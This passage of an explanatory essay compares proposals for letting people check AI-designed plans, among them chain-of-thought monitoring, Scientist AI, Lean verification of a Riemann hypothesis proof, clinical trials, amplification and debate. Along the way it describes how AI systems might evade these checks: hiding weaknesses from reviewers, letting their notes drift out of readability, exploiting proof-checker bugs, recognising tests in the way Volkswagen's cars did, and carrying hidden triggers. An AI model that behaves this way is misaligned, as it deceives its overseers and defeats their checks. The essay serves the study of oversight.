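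Drexler also says that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". The physicists could follow this rule because they had twenty designs to choose from. But the rule favours designs with good explanations, and a design can work even if its explanation is bad, just as lithium worked even though Cade's explanation of it was wrong. If planners learn that clear explanations get designs accepted, they will produce clear explanations for bad designs too. The physicists might also reject the best reactor because its magnetic method is the hardest to explain.

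In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad used the same name for a separate scheme. His Safeguarded AI programme, which relies more on formal guarantees than on human understanding, has since largely superseded it.

### Learning from the model and ignoring its plans

The physicists could also stop asking the AI system for designs and try to learn what it knows. This idea, called *microscope AI*, is associated with Chris Olah, who has spent years on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, noting that the account was his own interpretation of Olah.

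The physicists would train a model to predict the results of plasma experiments. They would then look inside it for what it had learned about plasma, and use that to design the reactor themselves. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate. People normally want its translations, but someone using it as a microscope would want the knowledge of languages it must contain to produce them.

If an AI system were used as a microscope, no one would have to check its plan, because it wouldn't make one. Researchers would have to understand the model before making a plan themselves. If they misread it, the mistake would end up in a human design, where their colleagues have some practice at finding mistakes. On the other hand, the physicists went to an AI system to avoid designing the reactor themselves. According to Hubinger, Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with AI systems that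 act, but thinks they might be usable for quite some time if people had very good interpretability tools and the leading group of developers was far ahead of the next.

Olah put more weight on using the same tools to inspect a model before anyone relies on it, and discarding it if it has learned something dangerous. His team practised this with a game in which one researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to work out what had changed by examining the network's insides, without looking at the pictures it mislabelled.

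Olah guesses that as models become more capable, they get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Larger ones are harder, he thinks, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need clearly. More capable models can represent those concepts properly, and he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects models to keep getting easier to understand until they are about as capable as humans, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

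If he is right, the microscope will begin to fail at about the point where the physicists most need it. Hubinger suspects that the final decline comes from assuming an unaided human reader, and that a reader assisted by AI might go further. Even a readable model could take a very long time to read. Olah imagines translating a network into code that people can understand, and says the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines.

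Interpretability has advanced a lot since then, but not nearly that far. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could see what these models were doing. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that when one of its models wrote a rhyming couplet, it chose the rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. They also reported that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

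The closest example so far of using a model as a microscope may be a result that Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced early in 2026. Goodfire examined a model that Prima Mente had trained on fragments of DNA from blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. Biologists could then study fragment length without the model. People did learn something from the model's internals, but it was a single pattern in a specialised model. Biologists were also already familiar with the concept of length, whereas the physicists would be looking for a method that no one has a word for.

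### Building only systems that people can follow

Conjecture, an AI company in London, wanted to build systems that people wouldn't have to decode afterward. In 2023 its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed *cognitive emulation*, which means building systems that reason like people, in steps people can follow, and that have human limitations for reasons the engineers understand. They wanted to use as little "magic" as possible, their word for processing inside a system that nobody can explain. Such a system could still contain language models, but only for small jobs whose limits the engineers knew, with ordinary software connecting those jobs.

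Here the engineers need to understand the system while they build it, and its users then need to be able to follow the record of what it did. If the engineers misunderstand the system, perhaps because one of the supposedly small jobs involves a lot of hidden planning, everyone will keep trusting a record that leaves out the important part.

Such a system might never have been able to design the reactor. If the magnetic method depends on an idea that no physicist has had, a system limited to human ways of thinking might not have it either. Supporters can reply that physicists got from falling apples to nuclear fusion by steps that other people could follow, and that a machine taking similar steps much faster could go further. But people would still have to read the steps, and an argument with ten million easy steps is as hard to absorb as one with a single incomprehensible step, although a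 team could divide the reading.

Conjecture continued the idea under the name "cognitive software", and in late 2024 it published a roadmap of systems it hoped to build, starting with better tools for programmers. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have gone in nearly the opposite direction, toward general-purpose agents whose internal workings nobody can fully explain. An approach that gives up capability for readability has trouble attracting customers when competitors offer more capable systems.

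### A system that explains and has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system designed to be capable without having goals. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty, so the answer to "Will this wall last ten years?" would be a probability. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, and would not reward it for pleasing people or achieving anything in the world.

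The system gives a summary of its reasons with each answer. A scientist or another AI system can ask what justifies any part of the summary, then ask what justifies that, and continue until they are satisfied. Scientists therefore have to understand the explanation before they act on the answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be mostly interpretable, as theories in human science are. Olah's guess about alien concepts suggests otherwise for models well beyond human ability. Physics already has compact, accurate theories, such as quantum mechanics, that most people find very hard to grasp.

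The proposal has a second use that requires much less understanding. An ordinary AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause various harms, and software blocks the action if the probability is too high. People don't need to understand the action itself, but they do need to decide which harms to count and how much risk to accept, and they have to trust the estimates. Even choosing the harms is difficult. Bengio and colleagues compare specifying acceptable behaviour to writing laws without loopholes, and say it seems impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case.

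Removing the system's goals doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky either. Suppose the physicists write a short program that generates a million reactor designs, asks the Scientist AI how likely each is to work, and picks the one with the highest probability. The Scientist AI has only answered questions, but the physicists have carried out a powerful search for a plan. The design they pick is also likely to be one whose chances the system overestimated, because they chose the highest of a million estimates. They could also ask the system about the design's dangers. If the training worked, it would have no reason to hide them, which is an advantage over a planner trained on people's approval of its plans. But it would still give a wrong answer about a danger that its theories don't cover.

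Bengio and colleagues also suggest precautions to keep goals out of the system, including training it toward an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world and restricting it to hypothetical questions. The second resembles the planner for imaginary situations that Yudkowsky thought might be somewhat safer.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero started with the paper's research plan and no working system. The proposal's central claim, that a Scientist AI could help scientists about as much as an agent does, still has to be tested by building a large one. The paper argues that the claim is true because a system can use predicted probabilities to choose informative experiments without pursuing any goal of its own.

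### Reading the system's notes

The most capable language models already write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer. These steps, called a *chain of thought*, are in more or less ordinary language, so people can read them. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which described these steps as a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

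The argument is that a current model has to use its notes as working memory on hard enough tasks. It can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A harmful scheme that needed many steps would probably appear in the notes too. A *monitor*, which could be a person but is usually another AI system, can read the notes while the model works and raise an alarm.

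A monitor can spot signs of deception without understanding the plan. If the notes for the reactor include a remark about keeping a weakness out of the summary for reviewers, someone who knows no plasma physics can see that something is wrong. But because reading the notes doesn't test the physics, innocent notes show very little about whether the reactor works. A system that mistakenly believes a magnetic field design is good will write sincere notes about it. Reading the notes mainly helps against deception, which the other checks handle worst. It catches honest mistakes only when the notes happen to mention a guess or a shortcut.

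Notes can also leave things out, as they did in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues on social bias. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but argue that monitoring is still worth having as one safeguard among several. They worry more that the notes will become less useful. If developers reward only correct answers, a model has no reason to keep its notes readable, and the language may drift until people can't follow it. Rewarding notes that look good may improve their appearance without changing the model's behaviour. Future models might also reason in internal numbers and write no notes.

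The position paper recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models. Suppose a developer found its newest model harder to monitor than the one before. The new model's notes would still be somewhat useful, but a laboratory that had relied on reading the older model's notes would have to reconsider before switching. The developer could keep the older model for work in which people depend on the notes, but it would perform worse, and customers may not accept that.

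| Proposal | What people must understand | Who | When | Strongest objection, and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only writes plans | What the plan will do, including harms nobody asked about | The people who would carry it out | Before the first step they can't undo | A search strong enough to find the plan may find a harmful one that readers miss. *Reply:* people can delay, share or refuse a written plan. |
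| Open agency | The differences between rival plans, and the criticisms of each | The people choosing, with AI advisers | At the first choice and after each stage | Planners and critics may share blind spots. *Reply:* varied training and opposing roles reduce this, and small steps limit the damage. |
| Microscope AI | What the model has learned | Researchers, who then make their own plan | Before there is a plan | It is slow, and concepts may become alien above human level. *Reply:* AI assistance may help people read them. |
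| Cognitive emulation | How the system reasons | Its engineers, and later its users | During construction, then as they read the record | It may be too weak to find what people need. *Reply:* human-style steps have taken science a long way, and machines can take them faster. |
| Scientist AI | The explanation, or, when it screens an agent's actions, which harms to count and how much risk to accept | Scientists, or whoever sets the limits | Before acting on an answer, or before the agent starts | People can turn a predictor into a planner by asking it about many plans. *Reply:* they can ask it about the dangers too, and it has no goal that would lead it to hide them. |
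| Readable chains of thought | Signs of bad intent in the notes | A monitor, usually another AI system | While the system works | Notes may omit the real reasons, and they can become less readable. *Reply:* long tasks still force current models to write much of their reasoning down, and developers can measure any decline. |

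## Checks that need no understanding: formal proof and trials

Suppose the physicists give up on understanding the magnetic field but still want a reason to trust the design. They need a check that doesn't depend on anyone knowing why the plan works. Mathematicians use formal proof for this, and doctors use clinical trials. People have now used formal proof to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a clinical trial to test a drug for scarred lungs, both of which AI systems helped to make.

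### What a proof assistant does

A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out most of its steps for expert readers to fill in, but a proof for Lean has to contain all of them. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author starts from the definition that an even number is 2 times some whole number, and writes the two numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. The author then gives *a* + *b* as the whole number that makes the sum even, and has to justify 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) with a rule of arithmetic already proved from the axioms. Few people write all this out by hand. They type short commands, such as one to simplify an equation, and Lean's automation finds and records the steps.

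The automation is large and may contain mistakes, and an AI system may have written the commands. Neither matters much, because a far smaller program, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every recorded step follows by fixed rules. The recorded steps are a certificate, like the filled-in Sudoku grid. *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

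In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof while the work is unfinished. Lean treats the missing proof as an extra assumption, and on request it lists every assumption behind a theorem.

Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, and mathematicians later adopted it. By Lean's own count in June 2026, more than 750 people had contributed over 270,000 theorems. Most of this work is in a shared library called Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that later authors can reuse anything in the library, so a new proof doesn't have to start from the axioms.

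### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other point where it equals zero has a real part of one half, so all of these points lie on one line.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He released a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the length of the Lean proof as 17,374,215 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years. Alpöge thinks a printed version would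 be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria, each of which rules out a different way of being fooled.

First, the formal statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement. It also predated the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write it, which removes the easiest opportunity to get it wrong.

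The Mathlib definition is the statement that every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, except the negative even numbers and 1, has real part one half. Excluding 1 looks odd because in ordinary mathematics the function has no value there. But Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1 by convention. A reader has to know this to tell that the exclusion is harmless.

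The definition takes up two lines, but it depends on many others. Volunteers made a file stating Alpöge's five main theorems without their proofs, and even that file had 51,692 declarations, because defining the zeta function in Lean requires first defining complex numbers and infinite sums. I doubt that anyone reread them all in a day. Better evidence that the definitions are correct is that people have used them and got the right answers. Loeffler and Stoll's project used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15 contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

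The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it compiled and that they got the same file of recorded steps. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection, which matched in all 61.5 billion bytes.

The compiled code also has to prove the intended statement. An author could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and prove that. To guard against this, the volunteers put Mathlib's statement in their own file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's library. Both tools found that the statements matched.

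The remaining question is whether the proof itself is valid. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland showed that the main theorems depend on only the three axioms that Lean users normally accept, so nothing they rely on contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. He then ran several checkers on the steps.

| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November | Time |
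|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles all 175,187 files | Passed | Finished at 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separately written kernel, on the complete proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, another separate checker, on the complete proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted | Finished at about 21:55 |
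| Lean's kernel on the complete proof, on a single thread | Still running | No verdict yet |

The joint statement a day later counted Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the complete proof.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model helped write the proof. People don't have to rely on Claude's report of the result, because anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the files and repeat the checks. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, did so and found no errors.

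None of this required anyone to follow the argument. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, not just a certificate, according to Techno-Science.

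### When the checker is wrong

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The usual remedy is to write several kernels in different programming languages, because a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, says this worked well for years. But Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models then became very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People also began to wonder whether an AI system told to prove something hard might look for a bug and exploit it. Breitner hasn't seen a system do this without being asked to.

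Using several kernels protects well against accidental mistakes, but less well against a search for a false proof that all of them accept, which is the worry with plans selected for passing. Such a proof would have to get past every kernel at once, and Breitner counts 36 checkers on a public site that compares them. Extra kernels wouldn't help at all if the fault were in Lean's logic, because every kernel would correctly apply the same bad rule.

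Breitner's answer is con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. His first attempt instead translated each step of a proof into set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and proved there that the step was sound. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use. The soundness proof for con-leche covers the checker itself, so con-leche doesn't have to justify every step again. According to the joint statement, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, both have such a proof relative to set theory.

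An older version of con-leche that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the Riemann proof, because it didn't support a construction used in the proof. A checker that stops at unsupported constructions is inconvenient but safe, since it doesn't accept proofs it can't check.

A malicious author might also try to interfere with the checking software, because Lean files are programs and compiling them can run code. The final checks therefore ran on an exported list of steps with no code to run. People still have to assume that set theory is consistent and that the computers and compilers worked, but those assumptions seem much safer than trusting the author.

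### What the certificate used to cost

Johannes Kepler guessed in 1611 that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with roughly 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

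Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%. He had already started a project to turn the proof into one that a machine could check, and he and a large team finished it in August 2014 using two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Hales wanted to convince the world, whereas Peter Scholze wanted a formal proof to convince himself that a result of his own was right.

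A formal proof followed Hales's announcement by sixteen years and Alpöge's by one day, but the two periods cover different work. Hales had an argument he understood, and people then spent years formalizing it. Alpöge's proof was already in Lean when he released it, but it still lacks an explanation for people.

AI has made translating known proofs into formal ones much faster. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same thing, compiled and checked the proof himself. The agents had a proof to translate, because one had been known since the 1990s.

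The one-day figure also leaves out a lot of earlier work. People had spent thirteen years on Lean, others had built the library and defined the zeta function in it, and Breitner had just finished his checker. A laboratory that wants a formal proof in a field without agreed definitions has to write the definitions first, and somebody has to read them carefully.

### Proving things about a reactor

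*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the physicists would need to get a certificate like this for their design. Its lead author is davidad, whose open agency scheme came up earlier. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has a mathematical safety specification and a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *verifier* then proves that the plan meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. If it can't prove that, it may be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

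For the reactor, the specification would cover wall temperature, radioactive dust and any other hazards the physicists thought to include. The world model would describe the plasma, the magnets, the walls and possibly the staff. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people would need to understand only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the AI system or the proof.

They would also have to trust the world model, though, which the paper says people should ideally be able to interpret. It ranks world models by how much safety they'd provide, from no model at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can see inside and models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The physicists would have to understand a mathematical description of everything the plan could affect, instead of the plan itself. That might be a good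 exchange, because the same plasma model could serve for a hundred reactor designs, and physicists already know how to argue about plasma models.

Some world models are much harder to write than others. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system translates computer code from one language to another, and the world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another example, an AI system that diagnoses diseases, needs a model of the human body.

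Even a proof about software can miss what happens in the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can change the data in the next row. A proof that assumed memory keeps what was written to it would still be logically valid, but it would not apply to these chips.

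The main objection to this approach is that nobody has proved the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to get strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks one of the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

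Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this and gave several replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the reactor's control software acts once a second, which is about 31.5 million steps a year. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee for a year is about 97%. If ε is one in ten million, it falls to about 4%. But the physicists can get evidence for ε only by comparing the model with real plasmas, so the proof still depends on the kind of experiment it was supposed to improve on.

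I'm not convinced by a second reply, which is that an AI system capable of disaster would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. The system might predict well using a model that no human could audit. To cause harm, it would also need to know only one route accurately, while a guarantee of safety has to cover every route that matters.

Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The physicists could ask a rival laboratory to look for errors in the plasma model, which they couldn't do with a vague feeling that the design looked fine.

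People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a range of things a person might do, and the verifier could check the plan against all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would do this for human psychology when the concern is an AI system that manipulates people. Too narrow a range leaves out the manipulation, but if the range includes everything a manipulated person might do, perhaps no useful plan would pass.

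The physicists could let an AI system learn the model from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that such a model is safe to plan with, since errors can also enter through the system's memory, its evaluation of options or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems should learn a model that people can analyse formally, and should measure how far its simplified version departs from the detailed one. It cites early results but presents the overall proposal as a vision.

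### Safeguarded AI turns to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with the aim of using AI on real physical problems under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, which would let the AI's outputs take effect only after verification.

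The programme has changed a good deal since then. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". AI had also advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that any capable model can use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the agency cancelled a planned second round of physical applications, although existing projects continue, and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme ends in late 2027.

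ARIA (2025) said it chose cybersecurity because AI is making capable attackers more common and because feedback comes faster in information technology. Dickson's objection has the least force in this field, because engineers can describe a computer far more completely than a power grid, but ARIA didn't present the change as a concession to critics like him. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

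Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Part of the programme is therefore about tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Trying it and seeing

If the physicists can't prove that the reactor works, they can build one and watch it. Medicine has the most practice with checks like this. In a randomised trial, doctors assign patients by chance to a drug or a placebo. On average, this balances the groups for age, diet and every other difference, including those that nobody has thought of. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. This reasoning doesn't depend on a theory of how the drug works, so a trial can show that paracetamol brings down a fever even if nobody knows how.

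Trials can also expose a bad explanation. In the 1980s, cardiologists expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 of those on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so the researchers would have judged them a success if they had counted only heartbeats and not deaths.

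The clearest case of an AI-designed drug in trials is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico's software chose a protein to target and designed a molecule to block it, and the company had a candidate drug in about eighteen months, by early 2021. Xu and colleagues published the first randomised results in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Over twelve weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on the placebo. But the trial had only 71 patients across four groups, and Xu and colleagues called for larger and longer trials.

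Designing the drug took eighteen months, and testing it up to that point took more than four years. If the software had produced the molecule in an afternoon, the same results would have come at the end of 2023 instead of mid-2025. Faster design is worth having, but it can save at most the time spent on design.

Luuk (2026) generalises the point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A more intelligent system chooses better hypotheses, so it wastes fewer tests, but each test takes as long as before. In his simulation, even a system that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical field and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap follows from his assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. The simulation also assumes that tests can't be shortened, and doesn't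 examine whether that is true. A system could shorten a trial considerably by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts who will get better, as long as the sign doesn't prove misleading, as irregular heartbeats did.

### Where trials fail

A trial with no bad outcomes can still miss rare ones. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 5% chance of seeing no harm (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives itself a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. By this rule the claim is rather generous, since a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without trouble. They add that the figure holds only while conditions stay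 the same, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years and had been used successfully millions of times before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox.

Harms that take years to appear are harder still to detect, because enrolling more patients doesn't reveal them sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers only until they gave birth would have missed this cancer, even with a million women enrolled. If an AI system designed a drug overnight, detecting a harm like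 this would still take years.

Trials also require that people can stop. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, so a small release of altered mosquitoes might spread it through a whole wild population. Scientists can study the insects in cages, but after the first release in the open, they might have no way to stop the spread. The physicists can at least switch a reactor off, but they can't build 3,000 of them. Most of their confidence in the large machine will have to come from small ones and from theory. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue for theory. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to under 0.4% a decade.

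Finally, a trial reveals little about how a system will behave elsewhere if the system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn the pollution controls fully on during it. The cars had passed every official test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

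Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an AI system could do this without anyone having programmed it to, by noticing features that occur only in tests. They add that someone could hide a trigger in a model in a way that is cryptographically hard to detect. More testing doesn't help if the system recognises all the tests. The West Virginia test worked because a car's software has very little information about the world and couldn't distinguish the test from normal use. That method may not work on a system that can design a fusion reactor, because such a system could probably tell a prototype from a power station.

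The reactor's control software, unlike a magnet design, could behave differently in a prototype than in the full-size reactor. The physicists could address this weakness of the trial by demanding a machine-checked proof that the software never reads the date, the location or anything else that identifies the machine it is running in. But the software would still need to know how large the plasma is, and it could use that to detect that the trial was over.

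## Using other AI systems to help people check

The physicists can't learn from a proof or a prototype whether the magnetic field will behave in the full-size reactor as the design assumes. They could still try to judge that chapter with help from more AI systems. A second system could look for faults in the design, and the physicists would check the faults it reported.

*Scalable oversight* is researchers' name for methods that let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, usually with AI help. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 found that people caught more flaws in summaries of texts when they had AI assistance. But a summary is short, and a reader can compare it with the original. With four thousand pages to check, the physicists need questions that are small enough for a person to answer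 and whose answers together let them judge the whole design.

### Splitting the question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. Suppose a physicist has to say whether a fusion reactor's magnets will hold the plasma for a year. She can't answer that directly, but she can write down five smaller questions whose answers would settle it, such as how large the forces on the coils are. An AI model answers them, and she combines the answers.

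Developers then train the model to give her combined answer directly. The improved model can answer harder questions, so she can use it as her assistant on a harder problem. The developers then train it again on the result. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

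If each question is split into five smaller ones, then after ten rounds one answer from the model represents a tree with 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, simple questions at the bottom. Nobody has worked through the whole tree, and each person handles only one split at a time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way, but they tested it on algorithmic problems, which are much easier to divide into smaller questions than problems about a reactor.

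Errors can build up. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers and each has a 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Some questions also stay hard after people split them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming, which experts may disagree about. The physicists would have the same trouble deciding whether results from weaker magnetic fields carry over to theirs. According to the paper, splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole.

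### Two systems argue and a person judges

In amplification, somebody has to think of the right smaller questions, while in *debate* an opponent does this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

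Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it's warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has no reply left that it expects to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has followed one line of argument and ignored hundreds of others about beaches and air fares. Following one line is enough to judge the answers if each system always picks the strongest argument against its opponent. Their whole proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

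Complexity theory makes this hope precise. Suppose a judge *H* can quickly check simple statements. If a system gives the judge a certificate *x*, the judge can settle questions in NP, such as whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. If a critic can respond with an objection *y*, the judge can settle any question *q* of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which asks whether some *x* survives every possible *y*. Each further reply adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of replies can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. One example is who wins from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves. A novice who can't tell whether a move is good can still watch two excellent players finish the game and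 then count the score.

A simulation of the reactor's plasma might have a billion steps. The proposing system states what the plasma will look like at the halfway point and at the end. If the end state is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the critic picks that half. The proposer then describes the midpoint of that half, the critic picks again, and after thirty rounds they disagree about a single step, which a physicist can work out herself. Irving and colleagues warn that this procedure fails if the simulation contains randomness, because a dishonest proposer could choose the random disturbances so that every step looks plausible but the final state is very improbable. This would be a problem for any plasma model that includes random turbulence.

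The PSPACE result also assumes *optimal play*, meaning that each system always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. In the plasma debate, the critic has to know which half contains the mistake. Real systems have limits, and Irving and colleagues admit that they have no solid argument about how such systems behave when they play well but not perfectly. They also describe a cycle that could occur in training, in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying again and wins.

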